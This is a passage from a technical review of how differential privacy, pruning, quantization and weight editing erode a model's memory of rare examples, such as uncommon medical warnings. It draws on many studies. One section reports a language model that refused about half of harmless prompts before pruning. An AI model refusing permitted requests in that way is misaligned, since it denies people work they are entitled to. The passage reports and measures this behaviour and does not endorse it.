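At ε = 0.5, for example, one record can raise the chance of "do not give" from 5% to at most 8%, while six records remove that limit.

A looser bound allows learning but does not guarantee it. Sanyal and colleagues describe a simple private learner whose accuracy improves with repetition. It keeps a list of every possible kind of case, flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, and then takes a majority vote among the labels for each kind. With two possible labels and ε = 1, the flip probability is 27%. The learner is wrong 27% of the time on kinds that appear once in the training data, 18% on those that appear three times, 12% on those that appear five times, and 7% on those that appear nine times.

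At ε = 8, the flip probability falls to 0.03%, so this learner would memorize nearly every singleton. The learner works only when the possible kinds form a known list, which rules out most real data. But it shows that an epsilon of 8 does not by itself make a classifier lose accuracy on rare cases. If a neural network loses accuracy on them at that setting, much of the loss is due to DP-SGD.

For strict privacy settings (small ε), Sanyal and colleagues prove that any private learner errs often on kinds of example that appear fewer than about 0.69/ε times, provided that δ is small and the other labels give no clue to the correct one. At ε = 0.1, this covers kinds that appear up to five times, and with ten equally likely labels the error on them exceeds 30%. When ε is above 0.7, the result does not apply even to kinds that appear only once.

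Repeating a warning in the training data helps the model learn it, whether or not the records are independent. Fifty copies of one patient's note contribute to training fifty times, but they also weaken that patient's privacy protection, because the differential privacy guarantee applies to each copy as a separate record.

### Early experiments on small groups and unusual images

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy much more for some groups than for others. In their most detailed test, they trained a classifier on MNIST after cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. DP-SGD with epsilon 6.23 reached 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

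Accuracy on 8s was 93% with clipping alone and with noise alone. With clipping alone, small corrections can still accumulate, and with noise alone, the 8s' gradients are large enough to outweigh the noise. When both are used, clipping shrinks the gradients so much that the noise drowns them out. A batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s, and clipping cut each of their gradients to length 1. After 60 passes, the average gradient for 8s, measured before clipping, still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. The model was still badly wrong about 8s, and further training could not correct it.

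The loss of accuracy on the 8s came from how DP-SGD works at those settings. Differential privacy itself did not require it, because for a group of 500 records an epsilon of 6.23 becomes more than 3,000, which is too large to constrain the model in practice. Larger batches narrowed the gap, though they also raised epsilon.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps in other data. Differential privacy lowered a face classifier's accuracy more on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training examples. A classifier of tweet sentiment lost more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. Class size was not the only factor, since a private model trained on animal and plant photographs still recognized reptiles well even though they were a fairly small class. A private language model trained on Reddit posts defaulted to predicting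 very common words. Its accuracy dropped for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and rose for users with very small ones.

These tests concern groups with hundreds of examples. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, studied individual images. They trained a series of models with progressively weaker privacy and recorded the smallest epsilon at which the models classified each image reliably. Models trained with strong privacy tend to misclassify the images that need a large epsilon.

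They then compared this ranking with four others, including one based on how far several ordinary models agreed about an image. Some images ranked low on the privacy measure but high on the others. Among the MNIST 1s, these included every 1 in the training set written with serifs, a valid but uncommon style. Carlini and colleagues call such groups "uncommon submodes". They call a second set "memorized exceptions". The ordinary models agreed confidently on these images, but the images ranked low on privacy and lay close to the boundary with another class. This set included clothing labeled "shirt" that looked like a dress or a pair of shorts, and probably some plain labeling errors.

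Private training therefore tends to reduce accuracy on both the serif 1s and the doubtful shirts, and the privacy ranking alone cannot distinguish them. Carlini and colleagues describe a private model's failure on uncommon submodes as desirable, since rare examples are the hardest to protect. That judgment is more appropriate for a personal photograph than for a drug warning. They do not report how much accuracy fell on each set.

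Sanyal and colleagues tested small subpopulations more directly. They trained models to predict gender from about 160,000 celebrity photographs, and used 11 other attributes, such as hair colour, to divide the photographs into 2,048 possible subpopulations. They combined every subpopulation with fewer than 40 test images into one minority group. The stricter the privacy, the further accuracy on this group fell behind overall accuracy.

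The CIFAR-10 experiment used Feldman and Zhang's scores to identify atypical images. With a very small epsilon, meaning very strict privacy, the model did poorly on all images, so the accuracy gap was small. Among models with at least 75% overall accuracy, stricter privacy widened the gap. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed the same pattern on law students' records, so the effect isn't limited to neural networks.

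An exception may be their most useful result for rare warnings. When they divided the celebrity photographs by a different set of 11 attributes, the subpopulations were about the same sizes as before, but private training did not widen the accuracy gap in the same way. A plausible reason is that the new attributes made little difference to how a model recognizes gender, so it could learn what it needed from the common photographs. If so, a small group loses accuracy when classifying its members requires something the model can't learn from the rest of the data.

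Sanyal and colleagues also prove that a private learner can have an overall error below 2.5% while its error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. Part of that gap comes from subpopulations that never appeared in the training data, on which any learner, private or not, has to guess.

### How clipping and noise suppress useful details

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analyse the training process itself, for a small neural network with two layers. In their model each example has two parts. One is a signal, u, which is identical for every example of a class. The other varies from example to example:

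$$\xi=A_y\,\zeta$$

Here ζ is random and A_y is a matrix that belongs to class y. The term ξ, which Zhang and colleagues call noise, carries information about the class because each class varies in its own directions. For example, if chest X-rays of one disease differ from each other mainly in the lower left lung, a model that has memorized details from that area can use them to help identify the disease even when the usual sign is faint.

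They measure memorization by how closely the network's weights line up with an example's ξ. Leaving out constants, they prove that after enough training this alignment is at least

$$\sum_{t}\frac{\eta\,\Lambda_y}{n\sqrt{m}}\,(1-p_t)\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2\;-\;\eta\,\sigma_n\lVert A_y\rVert$$

η is the learning rate, n the number of training examples, m the number of units per class, p_t the probability that the network gives the correct label at step t, and σ_n the size of the privacy noise. Memorization builds up at every step where the network is still unsure. Clipping slows this through Λ_y, which equals the clipping limit divided by the combined size of the signal and the variation. If the limit is 1 and the combined size is 10, memorization builds up at a tenth of the usual rate. The privacy noise then subtracts from what has built up. The bound on training loss also includes a term that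 never reaches zero however long training continues.

Zhang and colleagues next derive two bounds on the error for new cases. The first covers all cases, and a network can make it small by learning a strong signal. The second covers long-tailed cases, where the network relies on memorized variation. Privacy noise loosens both bounds, but it usually loosens the second faster because the noise in that bound grows with the number of input dimensions.

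Zhang and colleagues conclude that private training harms the tail more, and their abstract presents this as shown. Their theorem cannot establish it, because it gives only upper bounds on the overall error and the tail error. If the overall error is at most 10% and the tail error is at most 30%, the true errors could still be 8% overall and 5% on the tail. A proof would need a lower bound on the tail error that exceeds the upper bound on the overall error. Their definition of the tail also matters. They select the cases whose variation aligns best with the weights of an ordinary, non-private network, so they start from cases on which memorization already works.

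The experiments directly compare ordinary and private training, which the theory does not. On artificial data with five classes and 100 training examples per class, ordinary training did well even with almost no signal, as long as each class had sufficiently distinctive variation. Private training was nearly as accurate when the signal was strong, but much less accurate when it was weak, however distinctive the variation.

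The experiments on real images used small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, δ = 0.00001, a clipping limit of 1 and 20 passes through the data. Each test image was scored by how much its removal would reduce the spread of its class, and the high-scoring images were treated as the tail. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on high-scoring and low-scoring images, but private networks were clearly less accurate on the high-scoring ones in both datasets.

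This is good evidence that DP-SGD does more harm to images that differ from the rest of their class. It is weaker evidence about singletons, because the score measures how much an image adds to the spread of its class and ignores how many similar images exist. An epsilon of 8 constrains a classifier only loosely, so the result describes DP-SGD at these settings more than differential privacy in general.

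### Training for the worst cases

All of these results use accuracy, which gives every mistake the same weight. A developer worried about lethal mistakes could instead train the model to reduce its average loss on the worst cases, say the worst 0.1%. Mansouri works out what privacy costs under such an objective. With n records, a worst fraction τ and a privacy level ε, the smallest achievable error in estimating this worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor and as a share of the largest possible loss,

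$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\tau}}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon n\tau}$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error added by the privacy requirement. Only about nτ records provide information about the worst cases, so one record has 1/τ times as much influence as it has on a plain average, and a private method needs 1/τ times as much noise to hide it.

With 100,000 records and τ = 0.001, about 100 records are rare cases. The sampling term is 0.1, and the privacy term is 0.01 at ε = 1 and 0.1 at ε = 0.1. For the average over all records, the privacy terms would be a thousand times smaller.

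The privacy term is larger for learning than for estimating. When choosing among M candidate models, it is log(2M)/(εnτ). For convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, it grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and the same 100 records, it reaches 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The rates for estimating and for choosing among M models hold for the strict form of privacy with δ = 0, and their lower bounds extend to small positive values of δ. The convex result assumes a small positive δ. None of these results covers deep networks.

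A developer therefore cannot preserve rare warnings just by giving severe mistakes more weight in private training. This objective also gives more weight to records with high loss, which can include mislabeled ones.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, ask how little noise DP-SGD can use before its guarantee becomes nearly worthless. For one pass through the data with M updates, they prove that the noise multiplier must satisfy

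$$\sigma\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

or else an attacker who sees every noisy update has a large advantage. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 there are 390 updates, and the threshold is 0.29. Below it, some attacker can test whether a given record was in the data with rates of false alarms and misses that add up to at most about 56%. For random guessing they add up to 100%.

Noise at exactly this threshold cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten training passes, while epsilon was at least 103.7, far too high to give meaningful privacy. With batches of 512, accuracy fell less, from 70.5% to 59.8%. Ertan and van Dijk did not tune the networks for the best private accuracy, and they report only overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show which images accounted for the drop.

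### A language model trained with privacy from the start

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token collection as the earlier Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training mixture repeated some documents up to seven times.

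The team looked for verbatim memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact or close copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had reproduced some training text.

At this epsilon the guarantee restricts rare facts, because open questions have many possible answers and a model is unlikely to guess the right one. Suppose a model trained without a certain fact would answer a question about it correctly 1% of the time. If one training sequence contains the fact, the guarantee limits the chance of a correct answer to 7.4%. With two sequences the limit is 55%, and with three there is no limit. For a batch number that the model would guess one time in a million, even six sequences allow at most a 16% chance of a correct answer. The guarantee sets no such limit for a warning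 that appears on thousands of web pages.

| Model | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | HellaSwag (completing everyday text) | ARC-E (easy science questions) | SIQA (social situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 11.2 | 39.1 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 39.8 | 61.0 | 71.3 | 49.3 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private | 6.0 | 47.9 | 51.1 | not reported |

The largest loss is on TriviaQA, which depends most on recalling particular facts. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it. Gemma 3 is a newer model with an improved training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference. The other three tests are multiple-choice, so a weak model can get some answers right by guessing. Sinha and colleagues don't break the scores down by how often each fact occurs in the training data, so the score of 11.2 could reflect a loss of only rare facts or worse recall of facts of every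 kind.

### Public pretraining before private fine-tuning

One way to lose less accuracy is to pretrain a model on public data without privacy, then fine-tune it on sensitive data with DP-SGD. Berrada and colleagues provide the best evidence that private training does not have to widen the gaps between groups. They pretrained an image classifier on 14 million ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned it on two collections of chest X-rays with ε = 8. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient with a given finding above one without it. On the first collection, AUC was 89.2% with private fine-tuning and 90.0% without privacy. On the second, it was 79.5% and 81.1%.

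They then divided the patients in the second collection by combinations of age, sex and race, and averaged 20 training runs. The private model's gaps between groups were about the same as the non-private model's. Results for small groups varied more, but the average difference stayed close to zero at every group size.

Berrada and colleagues conclude that private training does not inherently cause the large gaps seen in earlier work. Besides pretraining, they used much larger batches, tuned the noise multiplier carefully, averaged the parameters during training, and chose a network without batch normalization, a common component that is incompatible with DP-SGD. They report similarly small gaps for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets, so pretraining does not fully explain the improvement. This agrees with the calculation for the MNIST 8s, where the privacy guarantee did not require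 the loss in accuracy.

The finding by Berrada and colleagues is compatible with the results about the tail, because it compares demographic groups rather than rare and common cases. Women over 80 may be a small group in an X-ray collection, but most of their scans show common findings and resemble other patients' scans. If private training lowered accuracy only on the few unusual scans in each group, the gaps between groups would hardly change. Berrada and colleagues also note that a group may need some minimum size for private training to be as accurate on it as non-private training.

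The public data did not contain the rare X-rays either, since the pretraining photographs showed everyday objects. Pretraining gave the model a general ability to recognize shapes and textures, which leaves less to learn from each private scan. In Feldman's terms, a better representation can bring an isolated example closer to others with the same label, so that the model no longer needs to memorize it. On ImageNet, where Berrada and colleagues reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, the public data may have covered the tail much more directly, because their model had already trained on 4 billion labeled images from the internet.

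For a written warning, public pretraining changes one number in the privacy inequality, the probability that the model gives the right answer without the private record. If the model has already learned about suxamethonium from public drug labels and guidelines, that probability might be 95%, and the model loses little accuracy if private fine-tuning limits what it learns from the record. If the warning concerns a drug reaction that only one hospital has recorded, the probability may be 1%, or lower if the pretraining data described the drug as safe. At ε = 2, the hospital's single record can raise a 1% probability to at most 7.4%, however good the pretrained model is otherwise.

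The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that the public data may also contain personal details, and that private fine-tuning does not remove what the model has already memorized. For the same reason, a rare warning memorized from the public data can remain in the model after private fine-tuning.

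## Pruning and editing a trained model to remove memorized content

Private fine-tuning leaves earlier memorization in place, so developers who want to remove it have to prune the finished model, edit its weights, or alter its internal activity while it generates text. Developers also prune models to make them smaller and cheaper to run. In either case, they usually decide which parts of the model are dispensable by measuring average performance, which rare cases barely affect.

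### Why small weights tend to serve few examples

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. The rule does not use the training data, so it can harm rare examples only if training tends to encode them in small weights.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two possible labels, each feature of a record has its own weight w, and training uses weight decay of strength λ. If a feature appears in a share f of the records, always with the same label, its weight stops changing when the push from the data equals the pull of weight decay:

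$$f\,(1-p)=\lambda w,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With λ = 0.00001, a feature that appears in half the records ends up with a weight of 8.7, and one that appears in a single record out of 10,000 ends up with 1.6. The smaller weight is still useful, since it raises the probability of the right label from 50% to 84%. But a rule that removes small weights will remove this one first, at an average cost of about 0.005 percentage points of accuracy. A wrong label on that single record would produce a weight of the same size.

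In a real network, each weight affects many examples and each example depends on many weights, so rare examples tend to rely on small weights but don't always.

### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, showed that a nearly constant average can hide concentrated losses. They removed small weights gradually during training, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate its effects from random variation. They also tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. These are their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images:

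| Treatment | Accuracy | Classes affected significantly more or less than average | Test images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

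At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by only four points, but the label given by most of the 30 networks changed for one image in ten. Some classes did better than average under pruning, but the losses in the others were larger than these gains.

The smallest effects in the table may be due to chance. The researchers counted a class as affected if its difference passed a test at the 5% level, and about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass that test by chance. Storing weights with 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it changed the usual label of 2,019 images. Many of those images are therefore probably borderline cases whose labels change easily. Heavy pruning affects many more classes than chance would, and it changes the labels of many more images than 16-bit storage does.

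Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong label or too little information to identify the right one, again compared with 9% of the others. Pruning therefore changes the model's answers on both difficult correct examples and errors. The researchers suggest that networks use much of their capacity on unusual images, and that cleaning the data might deal with some of these images more efficiently.

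A second study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), looked at under-represented groups. The researchers trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false-positive rate rose by 50% among men and by 6% among women. The researchers connect this difference to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training data, compared with 14% for blond women.

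A false positive in this task is a person without blond hair whom the network labels blond. The 50% figure therefore describes non-blond men, who are much more common than blond men. The published rates of missed cases give a more direct picture of the rare group:

| | Blond men | Blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized before pruning | 37.4% | 80.9% |
| Recognized after removing 95% of weights | 32.1% | 73.2% |
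| Percentage points lost | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Share of original accuracy kept | 86% | 90% |

Blond men lost fewer points of accuracy, because the network already missed most of them, but they lost a larger share of what the network had got right. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) uses a similar relative measure to compare popular and unpopular facts in language models. A relative measure suits rare cases better because their accuracy is often low to begin with. By this measure, pruning hurt blond men more, but the gap is far smaller than the false-positive figures suggest. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study on the same photographs, reports that longer training led to higher accuracy and less bias.

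### Rare facts in compressed language models

Recent studies find a similar pattern in language models. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), pruning and quantization removed rare answers first in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The same regularities appeared under all seven kinds of damage tested, including random damage, so small weights can't be the whole explanation. A rare answer may also have a smaller margin over the alternatives, so that any disturbance can change the output.

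The compressed models showed little sign of damage, so users could not rely on them to sound unsure when they had lost a fact. According to the study, average scores understate the loss where rare answers matter most, as with uncommon diagnoses.

*ACE-Compression* (2026) found that compressed models usually kept broad academic knowledge better than long-tail knowledge about particular roles. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' finding that quantization affected fewer image classes than pruning did.

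### Removing attention heads that a benchmark does not need

Those studies treat lost knowledge as a side effect of making a model smaller. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, pruned language models in order to stop them from reciting training text. They gave each attention head a switch and trained the switches while keeping all the weights fixed. Leaving out a smoothing step, the switches minimize

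$$\max\bigl(0,\;L_{\text{pruned}}-L_{\text{original}}\bigr)+0.0001\times\text{number of active heads}$$

L is the average loss on a benchmark, either WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) or LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage). Suppose a head matters for one token in 100,000, and switching it off raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005, which is less than the 0.0001 saved, so the procedure favours removing the head even if that token completes a warning about a lethal danger. If the pruned model already does better than the original on the benchmark, the first term is zero and small increases in loss add no penalty.

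With WikiText-103 as the benchmark, the procedure removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The number of training passages the model recited for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Some of this improvement may come from fitting the model to WikiText-103, since the researchers used one part of that benchmark to choose which heads to remove and another to measure perplexity. With LAMBADA as the benchmark, the procedure selected a different set of heads, so whether a head is redundant depends on the test.

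Removing the same number of heads at random cut recitation further, to 330 passages, but perplexity rose to 147. Accuracy on the corresponding LAMBADA test fell from 61% to 20%. A model can therefore have a low recitation count simply because it no longer works.

The count can also exaggerate how much memorized content a model has lost. If a pruned model still has an independent 95% chance of predicting each token of a memorized passage correctly, it completes a run of 32 tokens only 19% of the time. In Pythia-2.8B, the best token's average lead over the runner-up on memorized text fell from 8.8 to 3.6, still above the 1.9 on other text. Much of the memorized content may therefore remain in the pruned model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that their two benchmarks may not reflect factual recall, and they did not test rare facts.

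### Suppressing memorized text during generation

Pruning removes a component for every input. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* instead proposes a correction that leaves the weights alone and acts only when the model seems to be reciting. As in TRAP, the researchers compare the model's probability for each token with that of a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. They use the comparison once, before deployment, to find two directions in the model's internal activity. Activity along the first, u, tends to accompany recitation, and a change along the second, v, makes the memorized token less likely. During generation, the basic version changes the activity h at a position to

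$$h'=h-\beta\,(u\cdot h)\,v\quad\text{if } |u\cdot h|>\varepsilon$$

and otherwise leaves it unchanged. β is the strength of the correction, and ε is the threshold.

On small models trained to do arithmetic from partly noisy data, the selective method reduced recitation from 35% to zero and kept accuracy at 97%. Three methods that prune neurons or weights also eliminated recitation, but accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. On Pythia-6.9B, however, the selective method cut recitation from 89% to 7% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2, while the strongest pruning method left recitation at 30% and slightly improved perplexity, to 18.3.

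The correction is also less selective than its design suggests. On Pythia-2.8B, it acted at least once in 97% of memorized passages and 78% of ordinary ones. In the ordinary passages, it changed 5.8% of all token predictions from right to wrong. Requiring two consecutive signals before acting reduced this to 3.3% and kept most of the suppression. On a Qwen2.5-7B model that the researchers had fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the single-signal version turned 21.5% of previously correct answers to new problems wrong. The two-signal version reduced this to 4.9% but kept only a third of the suppression.

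The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 150 medical documents. At a strong setting, recitation fell from 91% to 3%, while perplexity on a separate set of medical documents rose from 1.1 to 20.9. A perplexity of 1.1 is implausibly low for unfamiliar medical text, so the model had probably seen those documents too, and part of the increase may be the loss of memorized text. When two signals were required, recitation was 60% and perplexity was 1.8.

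Exempting numbers from the correction, as a way to protect doses, hardly helped on Pythia-2.8B. The model's output kept 34% of the numbers in the original passages, compared with 32% without the exemption, perhaps because changing the words before a number can lead the model to write something else.

As with TRAP, a drug warning that the reference model has not learned looks the same as a secret. The researchers acknowledge that a strong signal on a token can reflect legitimate learning, but did not test rare correct facts.

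*Anchored Decoding* (2026) does include such a test. The method reduces copying by keeping a large model's word choices close to those of a much smaller model, within an adjustable limit. The researchers asked for biographies of people who appear in text more or less often, then measured the share of claims that were correct. As they loosened the limit, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people and more slowly for obscure ones. It also levelled off at a lower level for obscure people, because the large model was unreliable about them.

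### Editing weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorization in a model's weights without first listing the memorized passages. Curvature measures how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized example, curvature is high in some directions because a small change to the weights there ruins the exact answer, but these directions differ from one memorized example to another.

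Averaging over many examples therefore reverses the ranking of directions by curvature. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 10,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one example and zero for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.01, so the shared direction looks important and the direction that serves one example looks almost flat.

Merullo and colleagues split a weight matrix into components, each linking a pattern in the layer's input to a pattern in its output. They estimate a component's average curvature as

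$$\Pi_{ij}=\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

where μ_j measures how strongly input pattern j occurs across the data and λ_i measures how strongly output pattern i affects the loss. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, they edited three of the 32 layers and kept 60% of the curvature.

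The edit cut exact recitation of a set of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, recitation fell to 16%, compared with 60% for a rival method that needs examples of the text to remove. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities changed by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
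| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit removed more than the model's ability to recite memorized text. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A hospital could not accept that kind of mistake in a dose calculation.

The results for facts come closest to a test of rare correct content. Accuracy barely changed for the most common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model for the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive. The ordering by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data. Still, one would expect this loss from a method that ranks components by their average usefulness. The researchers estimated curvature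 from about 20 million tokens of general training text, and a warning that appears once in trillions of tokens would almost certainly not appear in that sample.

The same edit can help when the memorized content is wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the photographs. Editing the model cut the share of these random labels it reproduced from 82% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 67% of those photographs, up from 11%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. But most of the mislabelled photographs presumably resembled many correctly labelled ones. The test doesn't show how the edit affected correctly labelled photographs that had no similar examples in the training data.

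### Training a model so that memorized text is removable

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) argue that removing memorized content after ordinary training is difficult because the same neurons support both memorization and general ability. They trained a language model on about 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. This damaged the model's general language ability more when they removed the repeated stories than when they removed the random strings. They also prove, for a simplified network, that training favours solutions in which memorization reuses general features.

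A rare warning written in plain English resembles the stories more than the random strings, so switching off the neurons that store it could damage other abilities. Removing an error written in equally ordinary prose could do the same.

The obvious alternative is to reserve some neurons for repeated text and train the other, shared neurons only on the remaining text. Ghosal and colleagues found that this weakened the model's general ability, because the shared neurons learned nothing from the repeated documents. Removing the reserved neurons then weakened it further, because the shared neurons had come to depend on them.

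Their own method uses *memorization sinks*, neurons that are active only for certain documents. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons in the relevant layers were always active, and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each document has an identifier that switches on the same subset of the pool every time the document appears. Details of one document stored in the shared neurons tend to fade as the model trains on others. They fade less in the document's sinks, because most other documents leave those neurons inactive. The sinks therefore accumulate the details of individual documents, while the shared neurons accumulate what many documents have in common. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

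Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary training, loss was far lower on repeated stories than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models did. In small-scale tests, the method still worked when up to 10% of the repeated documents had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%.

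These experiments measured the memorization of repeated documents, so they do not show what happens to a warning that appears once. The mechanism suggests that independent reports would protect a warning better than copies would. If ten copies of one hospital's notice share an identifier, their details gather in the same sinks and are lost when those sinks are removed. But when ten hospitals each describe the same drug reaction in their own words, the descriptions activate different sinks, and the shared neurons are trained on the common lesson ten times.

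### Refusals in compressed models

Most research on safety in compressed language models measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Early results were mixed. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that storing weights with 4 bits, a form of quantization, sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that quantized models changed individual answers while their average accuracy stayed flat. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), which cites that result, reports that later audits still disagree about whether quantization makes models refuse more or less.

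Pruning has done more consistent harm. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studied small language models after whole layers were removed. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning, depending on the model family, and 29% to 51% afterward. Retraining could restore refusals, but the result depended on the retraining data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples brought back both behaviors. One retraining method that used no safety examples led to refusals of 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

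*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing just the smallest 10% or 20% of weights severely destabilized refusals, and attributes this to the loss of small weights that safety training had adjusted. If that is right, developers could protect those weights. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a pruning method that spares circuits linked to safe behaviour. With this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat judged 74% of prompts correctly at a pruning ratio of 0.3, compared with 58% for the same kind of pruning without protection.

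But such circuits may be hard to identify. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals in a model that handles images and text broke down between 30% and 50% pruning. At 50%, disabling the 30 components that seemed most important for safety left the refusal rate at 32.5%, compared with 32.6% when random components were disabled.

Refusal rates are also a poor substitute for a test of rare warnings. Safety training usually includes many examples of refusal, so a model can learn the general pattern and apply it to new requests. To warn against suxamethonium for one group of patients, the model has to remember a particular fact, so a compressed model could recommend the wrong drug even if it refuses every request for a phishing email.

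None of these studies directly tests whether a pruned, quantized or edited model keeps a rare correct safety instruction. Researchers could test this by adding invented warnings to the training data at known frequencies, such as once, five times and fifty times, along with equally rare false ones. They could then ask the model about both in new wording, before and after modifying it, and count how many true warnings survive for each false one removed.

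## Evidence from medical models

In most of the experiments so far, the rare cases were unusual photographs or sentences. Researchers have also pruned medical models, attacked them and trained them with differential privacy, and in those experiments the rare cases are patients. The results on differential privacy seem to conflict, with some researchers reporting that it ruins a model's predictions and others reporting a loss of two or three points. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how they trained their models and how rare their rare cases were.

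### Intensive-care records

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) were early to test DP-SGD on health data, in *Chasing Your Long Tails*. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise. They used records of 21,877 stays in intensive care to predict whether a patient would die there, whether the stay would exceed three days, and whether doctors would start a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They also trained a network to recognize 14 findings in 112,120 chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC in percent, where 50 is chance.

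| Task | Model | No privacy | Little noise (ε above 150,000) | More noise (ε between 0.7 and 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Logistic regression | 82 | 76 | 60 |
| Death | Neural network | 79 | 59 | 53 |
| Stay over three days | Logistic regression | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| Stay over three days | Neural network | 67 | 63 | 61 |
| Vasopressor | Logistic regression | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| Vasopressor | Neural network | 88 | 86 | 68 |
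| Chest X-ray findings | Neural network | 84 | 51 | 49 |

Of the three intensive care outcomes, only death was rare, and predictions of it worsened most. With the larger amount of noise, logistic regression lost 69% of its margin over chance on deaths, 47% on long stays and 33% on vasopressors. The vasopressor model lost the least even though it had the strictest epsilon.

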